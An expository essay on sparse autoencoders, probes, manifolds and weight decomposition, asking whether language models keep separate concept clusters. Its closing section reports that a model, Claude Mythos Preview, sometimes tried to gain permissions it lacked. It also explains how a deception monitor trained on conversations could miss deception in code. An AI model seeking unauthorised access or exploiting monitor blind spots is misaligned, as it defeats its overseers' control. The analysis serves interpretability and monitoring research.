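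They found both kinds of latent. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one, which had 768. When one of these 657 was active, on the phrase "make sure", the smaller SAE's average squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.52 for the larger one. On other text the errors were closer, at 2.70 and 2.23. Small dictionaries therefore leave out some features altogether, so a researcher who finds no latent for a concept can't conclude that the model lacks that concept.

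To test whether latents could be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the latents' directions instead of on activations. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 directions. For example, it broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model that saw only the labels of a latent's parts picked the original latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

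The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the pieces it found may not fully account for many latents. GPT-2 may also have learned a single direction for Einstein that lies close to those of related concepts, rather than assembling the concept from these pieces whenever it reads his name. Still, the result shows that dictionary size partly determines what counts as one feature. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

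### Different runs find different latents

Even SAEs of the same size can produce different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs latents across dictionaries to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

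Training more SAEs on Pythia reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still had no match in any of the others. Many of these had clear labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. SAEs that used a ReLU and a penalty on activations had more matching latents than TopK SAEs did.

Gerasimov and colleagues studied this instability with 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. Agreement was higher than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because the dictionaries were half the size and only the decoder directions had to match. Longer training reduced the instability at first, but about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

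Removing the unstable latents from the reconstruction had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, and less than removing the stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. The labels of the unstable latents also tended to concern fragments of words. But as a group, these latents covered much the same subspace in every run.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using an artificial dataset of 32-dimensional activations, generated from 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 ordinary features almost every time, but each latent for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe points in the same plane, and the seed affects which set the SAE learns.

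Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that two networks with the same underlying features will yield the same list of features, apart from order and sign, if the features are sparse enough, the networks don't mix them too badly, and the recovery method is exact. In one test, they trained pairs of small networks on 64 known features. With 32 neurons per network, the networks in a pair mixed the features differently, but their SAE latents matched closely. With only eight neurons per network, the latents matched less well than the neurons did.

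The theorem is less reassuring for language models. It relies on a guarantee about recovering features' values when their directions are already known, but an SAE has to learn the directions too, and it only approximates exact recovery. Two dictionaries that work equally well may still contain different features, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) emphasises.

Because of this instability, a group of latents found in one run may not exist in the next. A researcher looking for clusters should check whether the subspace the group spans reappears with other seeds, even if its individual latents don't. The instability isn't evidence for separate clusters, since a model with one shared set of concepts could produce it just as easily.

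### What each type of SAE presupposes

The concepts an SAE can find also depend on its type. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each type works well only if the concepts are arranged in a certain way.

A ReLU latent is active for every point on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie along a line, at positions 1, 2 and 3. One latent can be active for the concept at 3 alone, with a boundary at 2.5, and another can be active for the concept at 1 alone. But no single latent can be active for the concept at 2 alone, because any latent active at 2 is also active at 1 or 3. JumpReLU latents have the same limitation.

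Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. They measured each latent's F1 score, which is 1 only if the latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate.

Several latents together can sometimes pick out a concept that no single latent can. In the example with three positions, a latent active above 1.5 and another active below 2.5 are both active only at 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that this method also has a limit. No set of ReLU latents can jointly pick out a concept that applies at 1 and 3 but not at 2, because any latents that are all active at 1 and 3 are also all active at 2.

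TopK SAEs can handle some arrangements that ReLU SAEs can't, but they assume that every concept needs the same number of latents. Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded its number of dimensions. If chess concepts needed few dimensions and emotional ones needed many, a TopK SAE could describe grief much less accurately than chess, and a researcher might mistake this for a difference in the model's knowledge.

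To avoid both problems, Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from a learned point. It scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. In an image model, it had latents with perfect scores for four of ten classes of photograph, including French horns and petrol pumps.

They studied only mutually exclusive concepts, such as the class of a photograph, so their results don't show how well any SAE handles concepts that combine. A better SAE also wouldn't distinguish the two systems with four corners, because any method that uses only the activations receives the same four points from both.

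### Steering one latent often moves several concepts

If latents correspond to separate concepts, a researcher should be able to change one concept without changing others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences whose concepts they knew in advance. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each with labels for four concepts:

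- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

They could also control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and compared the SAEs with probes.

Most latents carried information about only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents. A probe usually needed about ten latents to reach its full accuracy. The probes identified the concepts better than any SAE, except when two values almost always occurred together.

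Mueller and colleagues then chose the latent that best matched each value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest normal activation. Probes on the model's last layer measured how much this changed the log-odds of each value. They calculated a latent's selectivity as follows:

selectivity = change in the intended value ÷ sum of the changes in values of other concepts

For example, if steering changes "past tense" by 2 and the values of other concepts by a total of 4, the selectivity is 0.5. When the two chosen values had a correlation of 0.1, ReLU SAEs had an average selectivity of 0.29 on Pythia and 0.25 on Gemma. TopK SAEs were more selective, at 0.84 and 0.45. Raising the correlation to 0.9 had no consistent effect.

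These scores make the side effects look larger than they were for any one concept, because the denominator adds up many changes. If there were eight other values, a selectivity of 0.29 would mean that they changed on average 43 per cent as much as the intended one. That is still a substantial side effect for latents that had seemed to carry information about only one concept. Part of it may come from pushing a latent far beyond its normal range.

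In another test, Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1 (1 means perfect prediction). The side effects therefore came from each latent changing several concepts by itself, not from interactions between latents.

This doesn't show that the model can't combine these concepts. When a model combines two concepts, some of its output depends on having both, as with the neuron in the earlier example that computes ReLU(p + s − 1) to predict that Wei is upset about the lost ring. Starting from p = 0 and s = 0, raising either one to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both gives 1, so the sum of the separate effects doesn't predict the joint effect. Mueller and colleagues measured only how strongly the final layer represented each concept, and a sentence's sentiment need not depend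 on its domain. Their method could test for combination if the researcher measured an answer that requires both concepts.

### Looking for clusters in a dictionary

An SAE returns a flat list, but researchers can sort its latents into groups afterwards. Li and colleagues did this with an SAE of about 16,000 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B. They ran the model on 50,000 documents and divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens. For each pair of latents, they counted how many blocks activated both, only one or neither, and calculated the phi coefficient:

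φ = (m₁₁·m₀₀ − m₁₀·m₀₁) / √(product of the four totals)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks where both latents are active, m₀₀ the number where neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers where only one is. The four totals are the numbers of blocks with and without each latent. Suppose "knight" is active in 50 of 1,000 blocks, "pin" in 40, and both in 30. Then φ is 0.66. If "funeral" is also active in 40 blocks but shares only 2 with "knight", φ for that pair is 0, because 2 is the number expected by chance.

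A clustering algorithm then sorted the latents into groups with high coefficients, which Li and colleagues call lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was most active on computer code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues also grouped the latents by the angles between their directions, without using when they were active. The two groupings agreed more than chance would predict, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier given only a latent's direction also predicted its lobe, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. So the lobes are not an accident of the clustering algorithm. But with so many latents, even a loose match can be many standard deviations above chance.

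Lobes show which latents tend to be active in the same stretches of text, but latents can occur together without combining, and can combine without often occurring together. For example, if a chess magazine printed an obituary beside a game report in every issue, "knight" and "funeral" would have a high coefficient even if the model never combined them. A block of 256 tokens is long enough to include both articles, so the two latents can count as occurring together without ever being active on the same token.

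Concepts can also combine without often occurring together. In the example above, φ for "knight" and "funeral" was 0, but two blocks contained both, and one of them could be a story in which a widow buries her husband with his favourite chess piece. Understanding the story requires combining the two concepts, though two blocks in a thousand have almost no effect on the clustering. Similarly, code and prose belong to different lobes, but writing a program to schedule funerals requires concepts from both.

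Counting only latents that are active on the same token doesn't solve the problem. In system 2, colour and shape combine freely, but the SAE's loss favours latents for whole combinations such as "red cube". The counts would show four latents that are never active together, exactly as in system 1.

The angles between directions aren't independent evidence of sealed clusters either. Prieto and colleagues found that small networks place words from the same passages close together, so the angles may agree with the lobes only because both reflect the topics of the training text.

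To test whether two lobes are isolated from each other, a researcher could steer one latent from each, first separately and then together, and measure an answer that depends on both. The researcher could then compare the results with those for pairs from the same lobe, as long as the two kinds of pair were equally rare in the training text. If only the same-lobe pairs had joint effects that differed from the sum of their separate effects, that would be much better evidence of separate clusters than any grouping based on when the latents are active.

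## Kinds of structure that probes and dictionaries can miss

A linear probe looks for one direction, and an SAE returns a list of them. Networks also contain structure that no single direction captures, including curved arrangements of values, relations between things, and computations spread across many weights. Researchers have different methods for each, and some also help them look for concepts that a model can't combine.

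### Features with several dimensions

The days of the week fit on a circle, which keeps all neighbouring days close but needs two dimensions. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be at opposite ends even though they are neighbours.

Any two directions span a plane, so we need a way to tell when a plane holds one feature and when it holds two. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that pass at least one of two tests:

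- Independent parts. The probability of a pair of values is p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b), so knowing a tells us nothing about b. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- Parts that never co-occur. The inputs divide into two groups that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them. An example is "breed of dog", if each breed has its own direction.

A circle fails both tests. If day number α lies at (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the circle doesn't make them independent. No straight line contains most of the points either. Real activations rarely pass or fail these tests exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how much information one part gives about the other, and how many points lie in a narrow band around a line.

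They looked for candidates by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. Each formed a circle with its values in the right order.

A model can have such a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", while Mistral 7B answered 31 and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143. Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral and Llama used their circles. They moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as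 replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results implied that the angle encodes the day.

The test for parts that never co-occur is especially relevant to separate clusters. Suppose one axis of a plane represents the strength of a chess attack, the other represents the depth of someone's grief, and no text raises both above zero. The two values are dependent, because a positive value for one guarantees zero for the other, but the definition still splits the plane into two features because they never co-occur. If a researcher then adds both features to a list, the list doesn't record that they never co-occur, which was the reason for the split.

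A researcher who records this fact still can't tell what caused it. One concept may rule out the other in a single object, as with dog breeds. No dog is both a poodle and a greyhound, yet we can easily think of a poodle chasing a greyhound. Or the texts may never have mentioned the two concepts together, as could happen with chess and grief. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based". In the earlier example of two systems with the same four activations, both pass the test for independent parts, although one can't combine "animate" with "odd".

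### Curved manifolds

A feature manifold is a curved shape with few dimensions along which a network arranges the values of a concept. A circle is a simple one. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a more complicated one while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. For example, a line that can hold 50 characters and already contains 42 has room for a space and "tin", but not for a space and "aluminum".

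When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe can be accurate even when the model doesn't store a quantity along a straight line. Replacing the activation's position in those six dimensions with the average for another count was enough to change where the model broke the line of text. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly warns that quantities such as the mean of a model's predictions can be locally decodable even though their representation curves substantially.

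Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would use too much space, while putting them all on a single straight line would make nearby counts hard to distinguish. The model has a second curve for the width of the line of text. Some attention heads compare the count with the width by rotating one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset, which produces a large inner product when the line is nearly full. A dictionary instead shows ten latents for the count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, and their labels don't reveal the rotation.

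Steering can also fail when concepts lie on a curve. January and July are on opposite sides of the circle of months, so the midpoint of a straight line between them is the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months. A path along the circle passes through April or October. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports that straight-line interventions leave the manifold and produce unnatural outputs.

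The shape of a manifold may be weak evidence of which concepts a model has seen together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle of months to a regularity in text, where how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. Yet at moderate embedding dimensions, the geometry persists even after they remove every sentence that mentions two months. They prove that this can happen when a hidden variable, such as the time of year, controls which words occur together.

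### Finding a manifold in a dictionary

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs divided each manifold among many partly redundant latents, whereas an ideal SAE would use a few latents that span the manifold's subspace and are all active together. For example, most of the SAEs represented calendar years with some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active for every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade.

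To reassemble the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a pattern of activity is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ + Σ hᵢ·sᵢ)

where the first sum covers every pair of latents. The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after accounting for the others. If "knight" and "clock" occur together only because both accompany "tournament", the J between them is close to zero. A negative J means that two latents exclude each other. With J = −1 and both h's at zero, the state in which only the first latent is active is about 7.4 times as likely as the state in which both are.

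Grouping latents by J recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also revealed one the researchers hadn't been looking for, which encodes how uncertain scientific measurements are. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, the measure Engels and colleagues had used, didn't separate the manifolds in this comparison. Bhalla and colleagues still regard their method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

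This method could also mislead someone looking for separate clusters. An SAE can cut one circle into latents that exclude each other, such as those for Monday and Thursday, so the method groups strongly linked latents whether J is positive or negative. If chess latents and grief latents strongly excluded each other, it might group them together and present two sealed clusters as one manifold.

Another solution is to build the groups into the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes block-sparse featurizers, in which each entry is a small subspace instead of a direction. As *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains, the method selects a few blocks for each activation but lets the model use every direction within a selected block, so a whole colour circle can be a single entry. In the vision model DINOv3, one block recovered a manifold of cabbages and cauliflowers.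 *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows one three-dimensional block reconstructing a helix. These dictionaries can represent curved features much more naturally than an SAE, but a list of blocks doesn't show which blocks the model can use together.

### Relations and roles

Wattenberg and Viégas call a list of active features, whatever their shape, a "bag of features". It records what is present but not how those things are related. Networks must represent some relations in other ways, such as through the difference between two tokens.

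BERT, an older language model, seems to do this with grammar. In "The widow consoled her son", a parse tree connects "widow" and "son" to the verb, and "her" to "son". The path from "widow" to "consoled" has one step and the path from "widow" to "her" has three. Wattenberg and Viégas recount the discovery of a fixed matrix M for which

‖M·tᵢ − M·tⱼ‖² ≈ number of steps between words i and j

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the activations at the two words. A probe that reads one token at a time can't measure this distance, so the researchers had to train theirs on pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest applying dictionary learning to the differences between tokens as well.

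The tags that bind a person to a country in language models are harder to find this way. Only the match between two tags matters, so the tags could be effectively random. A dictionary might then contain nothing that corresponds to them.

A network might also multiply concepts instead of adding them. If x and y are the vectors for two concepts, their outer product xyᵀ is a table containing every entry of x multiplied by every entry of y. For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the table has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Swapping the concepts gives rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), so the table also encodes their order. Multiplying the first table by y gives (10, 20), which is 10 times x, so a later layer with access to one concept's vector can recover the other. The table is larger than either vector, so a network would have to compress it.

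Every product would have its own direction, so a dictionary might list common pairs as if they were simple concepts and miss rare ones. A large SAE can do the same even when a network only adds its concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring architecture" might be too rare to find even if "inspiring" and "architecture" are both common enough. They also cite a real dictionary that had separate latents for prepositions in scientific texts and in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general.

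Those two latents look like copies of one concept in separate clusters, but they could equally be products of a shared "preposition" with two different contexts, which would be evidence that the model combines concepts freely. A researcher could check whether a single matrix turns many of the scientific latents into their poetic counterparts. Wattenberg and Viégas regard this kind of regularity as strong evidence that the latents are versions of the same concepts. If each pair needed its own matrix, separate copies would be more likely.

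The evidence that real networks combine concepts by multiplication is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite largely negative results for CLIP, a model of images and text, and some signs of multiplication in recurrent networks. Adding transformed vectors, as in the earlier example of the duck and the capybara, fits the design of language models more naturally than multiplication does.

### How features interact

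In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) argues that the same activations in a network encode both the identity of the concepts present, which SAEs can find, and their integration, meaning how they combine to produce something new. In Claflin's example, "surprise" suggests joy when it occurs with "birthday" and anxiety with "diagnosis". On this view, some of what an SAE fails to reconstruct is information about integration.

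To test this dual encoding hypothesis, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and used its latents to predict its own reconstruction error. The prediction has a linear part, which multiplies each latent's value fᵢ by a fixed weight, and a nonlinear part based on products. The usual formula for the products is

½·[(Σ vᵢfᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢfᵢ)²]

where the v's are learned numbers. If two latents contribute 2 and 3, this gives ½·(25 − 13) = 6, which is 2 × 3. With more latents, it gives the sum of the products of all pairs. A product is zero unless both latents are active, so it can represent an effect that neither has alone.

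Adding both parts reduced the reconstruction error by 23 per cent, or by 41 per cent when Claflin trained them together with the SAE. But the linear part accounted for more than 95 per cent of the 23 per cent reduction. The linear part adds up latents with fixed weights, as an ordinary decoder does, so it can't represent an interaction between two concepts. Most of that reduction is therefore not evidence of integration in the relevant sense.

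Claflin also measured how far the model's predictions shifted when a reconstruction replaced the real activation. In the jointly trained version, the linear part reduced this shift by 50.9 per cent, the product part by 8.6 per cent, and the two together by 51.9 per cent. The products are efficient for their size, since they use only 3 per cent of the parameters, but they add just one percentage point to the linear part's reduction. The additions make up about a third of the enlarged network's parameters. A comparison with an ordinary SAE of the same total size would show how much of the improvement comes from having more parameters.

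The most direct evidence comes from changing the value of a single latent. Claflin trained a second SAE on the network that computes the products and selected, from its 7,500 latents, the one whose activity varied most between formal, informal, emotional and neutral sentences. Changing its value affected four sets of output words, such as casual emotional ones ("totally", "literally"), in a way that wasn't the sum of an effect of formality and an effect of emotion. The p-value for this interaction was 0.027, so chance alone would produce a result at least this strong in about one of 37 tests.

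An ordinary latent that promoted only casual emotional words would also produce an interaction across the four sets, so this result doesn't show that the model multiplied two concepts. The latent's meaning is also unclear, because the texts that activated such latents most strongly tended to contain words like "that" or punctuation. The idea remains plausible, since a nonlinear network can easily compute something that depends on two concepts together. But these experiments are only weak evidence that a model stores such results in a distinct kind of code.

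### Mechanisms in the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) looks for a network's mechanisms in its weights, because the weights determine what the network would do on any input, while activations only show what it represents on a particular one. For example, the fact that the sky is blue may be stored across many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues argue that a single vector in the space of all the network's weights implements this knowledge. Removing that vector should change the output on inputs that require the fact and on no others.

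Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, divides the weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. The method recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks but required too much computation for larger ones. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less computation and is less sensitive to its settings. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method that reconstructs gradients instead of weights.

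Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, plus a small remainder. Each piece measures how far the activation extends along v and adds that much of the direction u to the output.
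2. Train a second network to estimate, for every token, how much the output depends on each piece. This importance g is between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a number between its g and 1. An essential piece stays at full strength, while an unimportant one can have any strength from 0 to 1.
4. Search for the combination of strengths that damages the output most, and train the pieces so that even this combination does little harm.

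Without the search for the worst combination, the method could produce a separate component for every training text, each of which reproduced the model's output on that text alone. These components would form a lookup table that showed nothing about how the model works. The search prevents this by turning some of the unimportant components back on, which makes such components interfere with one another and ruin the output.

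The final decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered for any one token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the dictionaries they trained for comparison, features kept splitting as the dictionaries grew. This makes weight components better candidates for stable units than SAE latents, at least in a small model.

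They are also useful for studying combination, because attention compares a query from one token with a key from another. One query piece in the model responded to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key piece responded to "it". Together they detected phrases such as "it is", in a computation spread over several attention heads. If a query piece reads direction v_q and writes u_q, and a key piece reads v_k and writes u_k, the pair's contribution to the attention score is

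(h·v_q)·(u_q·u_k)·(v_k·h′)

where h and h′ are the activations at the two tokens. (The full formula also includes a rotation that depends on the distance between them.) The middle factor depends only on the weights. If it were zero at every distance for every pair of a chess piece and a grief piece, that layer's attention could not use a match between a chess concept and a grief concept to decide where to look. A researcher could discover this without finding a single text that mentions both.

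A model may still be able to combine chess with grief even if separate weight components handle them. One component could send information about chess to a neuron and another could send it information about grief, and the neuron could respond only when it receives both. Examining either component alone would not reveal this. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet explained how components interact at such nonlinear steps, although a preliminary study suggests that the interactions may be simpler than they could have been.

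Some components also had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the activation pointed strongly along v or strongly in the opposite direction. This resembles the earlier case of two features at opposite ends of one line, which can't be active together. Bushnaq and colleagues added a training penalty to split such components, so a successful decomposition could list the two functions separately without showing that they can't be active together.

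The decomposition is less reliable than its sparsity suggests. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces greatly affect the model's predictions. A 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.83, but a 320-step search raised the divergence to 40. With only the pieces whose importance was above zero, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training.

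### Work without an explicit representation

Researchers use all these methods to look for something in the network that represents a concept, a relation or a mechanism. The strong feature hypothesis is the further claim that a network computes entirely with features, each with a direction and a single meaning that people can understand. If this were true, a complete list of features would describe everything the network computes.

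The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against a similar assumption about minds in an essay on styles of mental representation. He argued that a system can have knowledge tacitly, through how it is disposed to behave, without storing it as a separate item. Suppose a chess player decides how to move a knight by consulting an inner statement of the rule. The player also needs to know how to apply that statement, and if this requires another inner statement, the chain never ends. So at some point the player must be built or trained to act correctly without consulting another statement.

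The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a search through many possible continuations gave the first move a higher average value. The program must represent the chosen move somewhere, but it need not have a feature for the reason the move is better, because that reason may be spread over the whole search. AlphaZero's search is ordinary code wrapped around a neural network, so this example shows that a system can work this way, not that language models do.

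Another objection to the hypothesis is that a variable in a computation can have a clear job without corresponding to anything in the input or output, such as a counter in a program that repeats a step ten times. If a network had a direction for such a counter, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activated it might never work out what it was for.

Defenders can reply that few researchers believe the strong version. The weaker claim, that networks represent many concepts as directions, has a lot of evidence and is enough to make probes and SAEs useful. There is also a theoretical reason to expect directions, because when a layer makes a yes-or-no decision with a flat boundary, the direction perpendicular to the boundary measures how strongly an activation favours "yes". These are good reasons to use SAEs, but they don't support concluding that a network lacks whatever its dictionary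 leaves out.

Another reply is that apparently tacit knowledge may consist of directions that nobody has learned to interpret, and current methods can't easily distinguish the two. The circular representations of days and months count against the hypothesis if features must be single directions, but a defender can widen the definition of "feature" to include planes and curves. Each wider definition makes the hypothesis harder to refute and reduces what it predicts.

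To find tacit knowledge, a researcher has to study what a system does across a range of cases and which parts affect the results. Parameter decomposition might help if the knowledge depends on a compact set of weights. It would help less if the behaviour came from many tendencies that each had little effect alone.

### A ban on combination

A model that can't combine chess with grief doesn't need a feature for "keep these apart". The ban can consist entirely of things that never happen. Let p be 1 if a certain chess concept is active and 0 otherwise, and let s do the same for a grief concept. In a model without a ban, all four joint states can occur:

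(0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)

In a model with a ban, the last joint state might never occur, but p and s each still take both of their values. A probe for either concept can work perfectly in both models, and their dictionaries can contain the same two latents with the same labels. The models differ in which joint states occur, and a single direction gives only one number per activation.

The ban can also apply when all four states occur, including (1, 1). In that case, later layers never use the two concepts together, so even a complete record of activations at the layer that encodes them wouldn't reveal the ban.

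To detect this second kind of ban, a researcher can steer the two concepts separately and together, as in the test suggested earlier for latents from different lobes. If F is an answer that ought to depend on both, the interaction is

F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0)

This is zero if the two separate effects simply add up.

The measured interaction between two concepts can depend on the scale of F. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.8 when neither concept is active, and each concept independently halves it. The four probabilities are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which give an interaction of 0.2, but their logarithms give an interaction of zero. A researcher should therefore choose the scale before the experiment.

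If (1, 1) never occurs naturally, the researcher can create it by steering both concepts at once. A sensible joint answer would show that later layers can use the combination and that earlier layers fail to activate both concepts together. A nonsensical answer would be harder to interpret, because the later layers would be receiving an activation unlike any that occurred in training.

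## Consequences for monitoring and interpreting a model

A developer who monitors a model's internal concepts may not know what the model is about to do, because the same concept can be active when the model is planning an action or when it is recognising one to avoid. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an example from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that sometimes tried to gain permissions it didn't have on the computer it was using. When researchers blocked its features for security risks and unsafe code, it became more aggressive. It had apparently been using those features to recognise risky actions and avoid them.

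### Beliefs, goals and thought logs

Chalmers argues that to understand a model we need to know its propositional attitudes as well as its concepts. A proposition is something true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large". A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 0.25. Chalmers calls the search for these attitudes propositional interpretability.

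His example of "kill" and "humans" showed that a list of active concepts doesn't reveal whether a model represents an instruction or its opposite. Even if we know which proposition the model represents, we may not know its attitude toward that proposition. A model might represent that banks often refuse loans to a certain group because it believes this happens, or because it has this as a goal.

The long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. In Chalmers's simplest example, from chess, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A complete log is probably impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A logger could instead record only the attitudes active at the time.

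Existing methods provide parts of such a log. An SAE could list the features that are active as a model works, but some may not be concepts. Chalmers points out that a "sycophancy" feature may be active when a model flatters someone, even if the model isn't representing flattery. A model's written reasoning consists of propositions, but it can omit or misstate what led to the answer. Feng and colleagues' propositional probes recover whole statements, but only of kinds chosen in advance, and they don't separate beliefs from goals.

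### A log for several clusters

If a model had separate concept clusters, its log might need a separate vocabulary and grammar for each one. For example, if the model used one method to mark who did what in chess and another in prose, a logger built only for the prose method might report the wrong piece as the attacker.

Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, which is the part of the system that carries the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. Two copies of "loss" would be two vehicles with the same content. A log that recorded only the content would list "loss" twice without showing that one copy was available for predicting moves and the other for predicting moods.

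Writing the log in English could also hide a boundary between concept clusters, because English can combine any chess term with any term for grief. If "Sicilian" and "bereaved" were active together, a logger might write that the woman avoids the Sicilian because of her bereavement. The logger would have added that connection itself, and would need evidence that the model had bound the two concepts together to justify the entry.

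Separate clusters could also encode conflicting beliefs. If one assigned a probability of 0.9 to a claim and another assigned 0.1, an average of 0.5 would describe neither. The log would have to record both probabilities and the kinds of question each one affected.

Chalmers says that propositional interpretability doesn't require a language of thought, or an architecture built around beliefs and desires. He includes map-like states, such as a mouse's representation of places, because they can be right or wrong about the world. Doubts about whether a model has a language of thought therefore don't rule out thought logging, though some states may need a notation other than sentences. But the log would have to show which representations the model can use together.

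### Monitors that miss a counterpart

Suppose a developer trains a monitor for "deceiving the user" on ordinary conversations, but the model uses a separate copy of that concept when it writes code. The monitor catches 95 per cent of deceptions in conversation but only 1 per cent of those in code, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. If a tenth of all deceptions occur in code, it still catches about 86 per cent overall, so a developer who checks only the overall rate could miss that the monitor is useless for code.

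Adding more monitors increases false alarms. If ten independent monitors each raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless texts, at least one will go off on 9.6 per cent of those texts. Where the copies share a component, as results from truth probes suggest they sometimes do, a single monitor for that component would avoid the extra alarms.

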